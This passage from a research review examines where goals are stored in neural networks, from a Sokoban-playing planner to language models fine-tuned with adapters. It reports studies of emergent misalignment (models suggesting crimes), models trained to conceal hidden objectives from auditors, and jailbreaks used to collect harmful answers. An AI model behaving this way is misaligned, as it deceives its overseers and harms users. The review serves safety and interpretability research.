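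The rating also leaves out part of the training reward. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares to the same target, and started the network with both routes two squares short of completion. It chose the longer route, but when they left that route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network chose whichever route reached the target first or with the stronger activation. It normally takes short routes because plans grow by one square per convolution, so short ones usually connect first.

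The network learned to be quick from the step penalty, but its preference for short routes comes from the kernels that do the planning. Making it prefer long routes would probably require changing how it plans. This part of the goal is not cleanly separate from the mechanism for pursuing it.

The preference for putting boxes on targets is also built into the planning process. Target squares start the backward routes and stop the forward ones, and the final layers turn the resulting route into moves. The eight location channels also contribute. According to an informal note by Taufeeque and colleagues, ablating one of them changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. But no channel or weight represents the instruction to put boxes on targets. Similarly, the target of the maze planner designed on paper depends on how its weights connect.

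Some of the goal may also lie in the unexplained part of the network. When a box and a target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, routes tend to grow towards them instead of spreading in every direction. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know why, but this tendency could be an important part of what makes the network seek targets.

They nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. Whether that is right depends on how strictly one defines "value function". The network does generate competing routes and select among them, as a search algorithm would. But a route's strength mostly reflects whether it connects a box to a target, so one could equally call the circuit a path-finding procedure with its goal built in.

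### Why retargeting is hard to test

None of these studies reports an edit that made the network competently pursue a goal other than pushing boxes onto targets. The edits forced single moves, imposed routes and extended the network's reach. Someone could steer the agent anywhere by rewriting its next-move channels at every step, but the goal would then belong to the person or program doing the rewriting.

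A better test is hard to run in Sokoban because every training level had the same objective, which left the network without a second goal that an edit could switch it to. The agent in Heist had learned to fetch several kinds of key, so an edit could switch it from one to another. For Sokoban, a researcher would need to choose a new reward and train a specialist on it for comparison.

One could add blue squares to the game and try to make the network treat them as targets. All information about targets enters through the first layer, which reads the picture and has 4 × 4 × 3 × 32 = 1,536 weights, or 0.12% of the network. If these weights were changed so that blue squares produced the signals that targets used to produce, and the old targets looked like floor, the rest of the network should push boxes onto blue squares as skilfully as before.

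This edit would satisfy the 2022 definition with a small set of parameters but reveal little about how the network stores its goal. It is equivalent to recolouring the picture, which would work just as well on a lookup table. A more informative test would keep the input the same and set a new goal that requires boxes to end up somewhere else, such as next to a target.

The circuit might not be able to serve such a goal without changes to the kernels that build routes. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which reports the maze experiment this research grew from, describes a similar limit. The network in that experiment could connect any two points in a maze, which technically made it a learned optimiser, but the author thought its range of possible goals was too narrow for it to be useful in studying more capable optimisers.

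The Sokoban circuit lets us predict, before any retraining, which weights should change if the goal is separable. Fine-tuning the network to put boxes next to targets should mainly change the weights that detect targets and decide where routes start and stop. The kernels that extend routes and choose between them should stay nearly the same. There was no comparable prediction to test with the Craftax grafts, because nobody knew how that agent worked.

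### The cost of the explanation

The maze experiment dates from February 2023. In December 2023, Garriga-Alonso was still trying to reproduce DeepMind's Sokoban network. The first paper on the network came out in July 2024, and the weight-level account came out in June 2025 and was later published at a conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). The researchers do not say how many hours they spent, but a small team took more than two years to explain part of a network about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small. Computing power was less of an obstacle, because the interventions needed only ordinary runs of the network.

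They also had advantages that other networks may lack. Each channel is a map of the level, as in the cheese-seeking network, and individual channels were unusually easy to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which learn to break activations into simpler features, but these features predicted the agent's moves less well than the original channels did.

The comparison with classical planning was not obvious, even though Sokoban is a familiar game and search algorithms have been studied for decades. Taufeeque and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that they recognised it only because Chris Cundy, a co-author of the 2024 paper, insisted that the new one needed a short takeaway. Their account still leaves 21 channels unlabelled, and they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan.

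In the slides, they suggest the network as a possible test case for automating interpretability. They have automated one step with a program that labels a channel according to how well it predicts moves in each direction. On the network they had labelled by hand, the program found all four channels that broadcast the next move across the board, and three of the four that mark that move at the agent's own square. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed channels and false labels, was 73.7% for the box and agent channels. The program also found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of the four additional networks.

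This labelling program saves work when someone trains the same kind of network again, but it can only find the kinds of channel that the researchers had already defined. To find a goal with it, a researcher would first have to know what a goal looks like in the activations, and the Sokoban work has not yet established that. Automated methods for decomposing weights are meant to work without such predefined kinds.

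## Language models fine-tuned to have a known goal

Even after two years of work on the Sokoban network, nobody could check a claim about where its goal was, because there was no independent record of the answer. Researchers who study language models often avoid this problem by deliberately training a goal or disposition into a model. They know what they trained into it, and they can find every parameter that the training changed by comparing the model with a copy from before.

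Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that making a pair of models with a known difference is much simpler than working out the difference from the pair. A researcher can therefore make thousands of test cases and mark a method's answers right or wrong. The known differences are close to ground truth, but they show only which parameters the experimenter changed, not how the rest of the network turns those changes into behaviour.

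### Low-rank adapters

Most planted goals come from a technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The researcher freezes all the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for some of the weight matrices. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives the update to a matrix *W* as

*W* ← *W* + *BA*.

If *W* is a *d*ₒ × *d*ᵢ matrix, then *B* is *d*ₒ × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*ᵢ. The adapter's rank, *r*, is usually far smaller than either dimension of *W*.

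Many of these studies use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters that represents each token as a vector of 5,120 numbers. A matrix that turns one such vector into another has 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 entries. A rank-one adapter for that matrix has 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 numbers, which is 0.04% of the number of entries in the matrix and less than 0.0001% of the number of parameters in the model. Like a rank-one edit of a fact, the adapter can still change every entry in the matrix.

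A rank-one adapter uses a row *A* to reduce the input to a single number, then adds that multiple of a column *B* to the output. It can therefore only push the output forwards or backwards along one direction. Suppose *A* is (1, 2) and *B* is (3, −1). For the input (1, 1), *A* gives 3, so the adapter adds (9, −3). For the input (2, −1), *A* gives 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

Other adapters often learn to do much the same. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that trained adapters added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Nearly all of an adapter's vectors pointed in the same direction or exactly the opposite one.

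Adapters also take little compute to train. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training one rank-32 adapter took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

### Narrow training and broad harm

The planted disposition that researchers have studied most was unexpected. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not responsible. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% on eight selected questions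 and 6% on 48 preregistered ones.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that models became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment. The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned through reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers. Because a reward carries much less information than thousands of written answers, Wang and colleagues suspect that training activates something the model already represents.

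Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) gave smaller, open models this disposition by training adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. A single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and a second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers again rose sharply.

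Coherence can also stay fairly high overall. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on the same model, 27.7% of answers were misaligned, and the average coherence score was 85.9.

The smaller models also seemed to share a mechanism. Soligo and colleagues compared the direction in activation space that distinguishes a misaligned model from an aligned one across models trained on different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Soligo and colleagues also found that removing the direction taken from one misaligned model reduced misalignment in others.

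Later experiments make the result look less general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment increased. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced it, as expected. The three datasets that gave such similar directions all consist of advice, so their shared format may partly explain the similarity.

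The size of the adapter also affects how often the model gives misaligned answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Among coherent prose answers, the rate of misalignment fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64, and fine-tuning every weight produced almost none. A very small adapter may lack the capacity to learn the narrow task, so that training instead adjusts a general trait with a similar effect. If so, some of the broad disposition would come from the method used to instill it.

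Even the original control does not always hold in smaller models. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was given an educational framing, 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned.

### A trait the model already had

Nadaf wanted to know whether fine-tuning creates the harmful disposition or makes use of something already in the model. He had the unmodified model read each of a set of answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in activations had to come from the prompt. He reduced these differences to four directions for each of four unrelated subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

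He then removed the shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect. The random directions and vector are good controls, but all the results come from one model, and removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

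The same approach failed when Nadaf applied it to weights. Removing the directions from the weight updates during training left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal. He also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, but none of them removed the disposition. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the signal re-formed in the space the edit had cleared.

In this respect the fine-tuned model resembles the thermostat with a dial. A small adapter can change the model's goal, but the mechanism that responds to the goal is in the frozen weights. A researcher who knows where the adapter is still doesn't know where in those weights to find the mechanism.

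More than one set of internal directions may also be able to produce the same behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising a chosen set of internal features during fine-tuning. With longer training, misalignment returned. Penalising a larger set of features reduced it again, which suggests that the model had begun to use other directions in the same layer. A set of directions that seems necessary after a short training run may therefore be only the easiest set for the model to use.

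### Is a harmful disposition a goal?

The 2022 definition requires the changed network to pursue a new metric as competently as the original pursued the old one. For the fine-tuned models, the natural new metric is the share of answers that are harmful, and they score badly on it. A network that gives a harmful answer one time in five is far below the best achievable score. By comparison, an agent retargeted from stars to gems would have to reach nearly every gem to meet the definition.

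Harmful answers are also weak evidence of a goal. Someone who suggests robbing a bank when asked about money has not taken any steps towards a robbery. Wang and colleagues found that their reasoning models sometimes mentioned an alternative character, such as a "bad boy persona", while working out an answer, which is consistent with a change in the character the model plays. A character can have many goals, or only a manner of speaking, and may not pursue the same goal from one question to the next.

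None of these studies appears to compare the planted models with a model trained to be skilled at causing harm. Coherence is a much lower standard than capability, because a model can write clear sentences after losing much of its ability in mathematics or programming. Nadaf measured capability, but only for the interventions that prevent misalignment, and he reports that they have drawbacks. A proper test would give the original and fine-tuned models the same difficult problems, to see what the adapter damaged. It would also test the fine-tuned models on tasks in which causing harm takes planning, and compare them with a model trained for those tasks.

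Parameters are as hard to count here as they were for rank-one edits of facts, because 10,240 trained numbers can change 26 million original parameters. A size-matched control is missing. It would involve training an equally small adapter on each of many other matrices and checking how often this produces the same disposition.

### Comparing a model with its base

If planting a goal changes a model in a recognisable way, researchers might be able to find the goal by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Wang and colleagues made this comparison using a sparse autoencoder that broke GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They used 44 questions that could elicit misaligned answers to measure how much fine-tuning raised each feature's average activation, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then added each of these to the original model's activations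 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. The strongest corresponds to a toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

That search needs questions that already bring out the disposition, so it suits a researcher who knows what is wrong with a model and wants to know why. Minder, Dumas and colleagues needed no such questions in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret these averages, they translated them into related words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When they did the latter to a model trained on risky financial advice, it answered a request for a joke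 about a barista by recommending high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, as a test of how informative they were. The test covered 33 models, trained to treat false claims as true, give bad advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required only the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

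| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The method takes little computation, since it needs only short runs of the two models and a few prompts for the agent. But its success depends on how narrow the fine-tuning was. Minder and colleagues suspect that a model trained on thousands of documents about one subject learns to favour that subject everywhere, because doing so always helps during training. For models with false beliefs, mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, and one unrelated document for every ten training documents was enough to weaken them substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2.

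The mixing sometimes also weakened the planted beliefs, most clearly in a small Llama model, which may explain part of the loss. But a model can apparently hold a planted belief that doesn't show in the first few tokens of every text. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which is much closer to how developers train the models people use.

Goel and colleagues tried to get a model to describe a change to its own weights. They fine-tuned thousands of versions of a base model, each with a different planted topic that it mentioned only in response to a trigger. One version, for example, mentioned basketball only if the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained one further adapter. Adding this adapter to any of the versions makes it say what topic it was trained on when asked.

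Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one weight differences, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the remaining 100. On a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 for one model with 4 billion parameters and 4.82 for another. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models scored only 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter also worked on differences of higher rank, though its accuracy dropped for one of the models when fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

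The adapters did much worse on kinds of difference they had not been trained on. A second adapter, trained to summarise news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22 on that task and 1.22 on hidden topics. The topic adapter did equally badly on news stories. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the trigger instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five base models.

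Making the training set also takes the most computing time. If each weight difference took 20 minutes to train, 4,660 of them would take about 65 days on one processor. Goel and colleagues used smaller adapters, so their training time was probably shorter, but a training set with many kinds of goal would have to be larger. They also do not know whether the method uses the weights themselves or the activations they produce. In either case, it returns a description of the planted topic and does not identify any parameters.

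### Detecting a goal in an audit

In an audit, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective related to exploiting flaws in its reward, and trained it further to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that then investigated the model found the objective. Goel and colleagues note that the teams did not have access to the original model, so they could not compare the two.

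Such an exercise takes a lot of human effort, and a team that has learned the answer cannot take part again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used rank-64 adapters to plant 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, varying whether the training data described or demonstrated the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each of the 56 resulting models, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

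| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prompting the model to continue text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

Tools that look inside the model helped on some of the easier targets. For one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation alone, eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with prompting tools. Across models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with conversation alone. Some tools distracted it with noisy evidence, and in other cases it saw relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

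The best tools in *AuditBench* don't use activations or weights, so an audit can succeed without revealing anything about where a goal is. Researchers can't use a successful audit to determine which parameters to change, but it can give them a description of the goal, which most locating methods need as input.

The collection could still be used to test methods for locating the parameters behind a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to install each behaviour and another to conceal it, then added the two together, so a method could be scored on whether it separates the change that causes the behaviour from the change that hides it. They warn, however, that narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to audit than models whose problems develop more diffusely.

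### Where planted goals stop being informative

The experimenter chooses where to attach an adapter. If it is attached to a single matrix, fine-tuning can produce the new disposition only by changing the model at that matrix. If fine-tuning succeeds, this shows that a change there is sufficient, but not that ordinary training, which can change any weight, would have put the disposition in the same place.

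Adapters can also store almost anything. Goel and colleagues used one adapter design to install thousands of topics, and Sheshadri and colleagues used one to install 14 behaviours. Each set of parameters would pass the novel-goal test derived from the ideal search, since retraining the same parameters is enough to install another goal. Passing the test therefore tells us much more about the capacity of adapters than about where models store their goals.

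Comparing models is also limited because it requires a similar model that lacks the goal. For a planted goal, the base model serves this purpose. When a goal develops gradually over ordinary training, an earlier copy of the model also lacks many of the later model's skills and much of its knowledge. The difference between the two copies therefore includes changes in skills and knowledge as well as the goal. Jose had the same problem when he subtracted the weights of his small agents. Finding a goal that nobody planted therefore requires looking inside a single model.

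### Value neurons in reasoning models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of reward in models that nobody had given a hidden goal. They trained a probe to predict, from one layer's activations, whether the model would eventually answer a problem correctly. The probe predicted about as well after they removed more than 99% of its inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, though each is one number in the vector that a layer passes on, not a unit with its own weights.

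Xu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by setting 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The table gives its average accuracy on 500 mathematics problems across separate tests of four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
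| Neurons chosen by a probe that predicts the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 65.8% |

These size-matched controls are stronger than those in most of the work on small agents. Xu and colleagues also checked for general damage. Setting one layer's value neurons to zero cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points.

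The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with positions in the model's vectors that carry unusually large activations. If so, setting them to zero could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to reward. The paper also does not establish whether probes trained on different samples of the model's answers would choose the same neurons. Before the model starts writing, the value neurons' predictions are only modestly accurate. Their AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems, compared with 0.62 for question length alone.

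A larger problem is that the "value" these neurons represent is the predicted chance of a correct answer, much as the Sokoban network's activations predicted its future reward. A network can estimate how well it is doing without that estimate determining what it tries to do. Setting the neurons to zero also made the model much worse at mathematics, whereas changing its goal should have left that ability intact. To show that the neurons encode a goal, researchers would have to change them, or the weights applied to their outputs, and make the model competently pursue something other than correct answers.

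### Individual weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closer to the 2022 definition by searching for individual weights. They started with ordinary chat models, which usually refuse harmful requests, and used jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals) to collect harmful answers. For each weight *w*, they computed

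*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is a loss that falls as the harmful answers become more probable. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make those answers less likely. This is the same linear estimate as in attribution patching, but applied to parameters, with zero as the alternative value. Orgad and colleagues took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

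Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Removing the next weights in the ranking, or random weights of similar magnitude, did not have the same effect. Removing weights found with requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the set was not specific to one kind of request.

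Orgad and colleagues tested the models on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Most scores stayed about the same, but instruction following fell the most, partly because the models became too cautious and refused some harmless requests. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from other abilities.

However, they mostly removed an ability. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers, but they could no longer write a competent harmful answer. Further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the ability. Orgad and colleagues say the removed weights are necessary but not sufficient for it, since a model that keeps only those weights stops working. Removing the weights also doesn't give the model a different goal.

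They also applied the method to emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning produces this disposition, but they searched for it in the original model's weights rather than in the adapter. They used answers from a narrowly fine-tuned model to score the original model's weights, removed the selected weights, and then fine-tuned the original model. It still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights found with one narrow dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another. This is some of the best evidence so far that a general disposition produced by fine-tuning depends on particular weights that were in the model beforehand.

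Orgad and colleagues' result also contrasts with Nadaf's failure to remove the disposition by editing weights. Nadaf edited models after fine-tuning and worked with directions, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed individual weights before fine-tuning, and either difference could explain why the results differ. The return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* suggests testing whether the pruned models also become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned for much longer. If they did, the removed weights would make the disposition easier to learn but would not be necessary for it.

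## Splitting a network's parameters into components

Parameter decomposition uses an optimiser to divide all of a network's weights into parts, called components, before anyone interprets them. It doesn't need a list of the kinds of part to look for, unlike the program that labels channels in the Sokoban network. If the division is good, researchers can search for goal-encoding parameters among thousands of components instead of millions of individual weights.

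A component is a list of numbers as long as the network's whole parameter list, rather than a subset of the weights. The components add up to the network's parameters, so if a weight is 5, one component might contribute 3 to it and another 2. A component can therefore span an entire matrix while following a single direction, as a rank-one edit does.

### What makes a good split

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It adjusts a set of components *P*ᵢ to keep three losses small. The faithfulness loss,

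‖θ − Σᵢ *P*ᵢ‖²,

is zero when the components add up to the original parameters θ. The minimality loss limits how many components the network needs at once. For each input *x*, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then builds a network from the *k* components with the largest estimates and measures

*D*(*f*(*x*, θ), *f*(*x*, top *k*)),

the difference between the two networks' outputs. The simplicity loss is

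Σᵢ *s*ᵢ(*x*) Σₗ rank(*P*ᵢₗ),

where *s*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if component *i* is among the top *k* and 0 otherwise, and the inner sum adds up that component's rank in every matrix *l*. Without this loss, the whole network could count as a single component. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* presents the losses as a way to find the shortest description of the parts that a network uses on each input.

One example is a matrix with rows (2, −1, −1) and (0, 2, −2), which compresses three inputs into two numbers. Only one input is on at a time. The designer gave each input its own column, so the correct split has three components with one column each. The table compares this split with two others.

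| Split | Components | Rank of each | Average number needed per input | Average total rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| By row | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| By column | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three splits are faithful. Keeping the matrix whole does badly on simplicity, and splitting it by row does badly on minimality because the second and third inputs each need both rows. Only the split by column does well on all three criteria. A standard factorisation would not produce this split, because it divides a matrix of rank two into only two parts.

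*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a larger test on a toy network that Braun and colleagues introduced. Decomposition split one of the network's matrices into 100 mechanisms, one for each of the network's inputs.

This method is hard to scale because each component has as many parameters as the whole network. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose *k* in advance, though some inputs may need more components than others. If *k* is too small, the optimiser has to merge unrelated mechanisms.

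### Rank-one parts and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a cheaper method that splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σᵢ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads its input along the direction *V*ᵢ and writes to the output along *U*ᵢ, as a rank-one adapter does. Storing these two directions takes far less memory than storing a component as large as the network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as the three-input example requires.

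The method also has no fixed *k*. Instead, a second network learns to predict an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. During training, the method draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*.

If *g* is 1, the subcomponent always stays intact. If *g* is 0.2, the mask can fall anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every importance down. A low importance therefore amounts to a prediction that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, will make no difference. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. (Goodfire is an interpretability company where several of the researchers work.)

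A rank-one subcomponent may be only part of a mechanism. In one toy network, 50 subcomponents were active on every input, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets them as one component of rank 50. Researchers still have to decide which subcomponents belong together.

### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a complete language model for the first time, though a small one. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

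Bushnaq and colleagues found that random masks are too weak a test. When they trained with random masks alone, an adversary could make the masked model's output worse than random. Suppose a decomposition contains 100 pairs of subcomponents that cancel out, with one member of each pair pushing the output up by 1 and the other pushing it down by 1. Random masks typically leave a net push of about 4, because the imbalances they create in different pairs mostly cancel. An adversary that keeps every upward member and removes every downward one gets a net push of 100.

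Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also trains against masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. The full loss is

*L* = *β*₁*L*_adversarial + *β*₂*L*_random + *β*₃*L*_importance + *β*₄*L*_frequency + *β*₅*L*_remainder.

The adversarial and random terms measure how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's. The importance term adds up *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents and averages the result over tokens, with the exponent *p* falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. The frequency term multiplies each *g*ᵖ by log₂(1 + *F*), where *F* is that subcomponent's total *g*ᵖ over the whole batch. This gives one subcomponent that matters on every token a larger penalty than two that each matter on half of them. The remainder term penalises any part of the original weights that the subcomponents don't account for.

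Masking in every combination also rules out decompositions that reproduce the model's predictions but reveal nothing about how it works. Otherwise, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training text, with whatever weights produce the right predictions, and match the model perfectly on those texts. Such a decomposition fails once the masks can switch the components for other texts back on.

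Requiring a decomposition to resist an adversary completely would be too strict. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, and its idle circuits then add a little noise. This noise normally averages out, but an adversary could keep only the part that pushes in one direction. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choices on every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults.

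The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 52 billion for training the original model. But the dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model.

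### How much of the model the components capture

The researchers allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only 9,972. Each token needed 205 on average. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
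|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. They caution that the comparison assumes both original models were trained about equally efficiently.

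The decomposition has limited resistance to an adversary that searches for harmful masks. The divergence from the original model's predictions, where zero means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this matters only if somebody is likely to remove such a combination in practice. Someone searching for a goal would try a great many combinations, so they might remove an essential one without intending to.

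The main alternatives to parameter decomposition are transcoders, which replace a feed-forward block with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. With the usual training for each method, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. The best transcoders then increased the prediction loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for parameter decomposition. However, the same transcoders increased the loss by about 3 when each replacement received the slightly wrong output of the one before it, which had not happened during their training. The increase for parameter decomposition stayed about the same under this condition.

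Giving a transcoder more units also tends to make it split one feature into several narrower ones. Parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had room for half the standard number or four times as many. This comparison used a stricter test of which subcomponents were in use. A stable count is useful for a goal search because the number of candidates doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting.

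The candidates are less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the read and write directions taken separately, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Before training, the figure for the separate directions was 0.13. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81 and 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a researcher who finds a goal in one decomposition would need to check that the same edit also works when made through another.

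### Small behaviours that use many components

The researchers traced which subcomponents the model needs for one simple prediction. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing one subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing another instead lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could make the prediction with everything else removed, and found that 14 were enough. But the prediction failed completely when an adversary could partly restore the others. The set that withstood the adversary had 158. The researchers call their explanation incomplete because, even with this larger set, it describes how strongly the subcomponents influence one another but not how they compute the answer.

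The gap between 14 and 158 suggests that a search for the smallest set can miss most of the mechanism if it removes everything outside the set and checks only one behaviour.

The researchers also edited the model through a single subcomponent. Six subcomponents in one matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but mostly ignore the same character elsewhere. To make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, the researchers kept one subcomponent's read direction and replaced its write direction with the direction for the letter "o". The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

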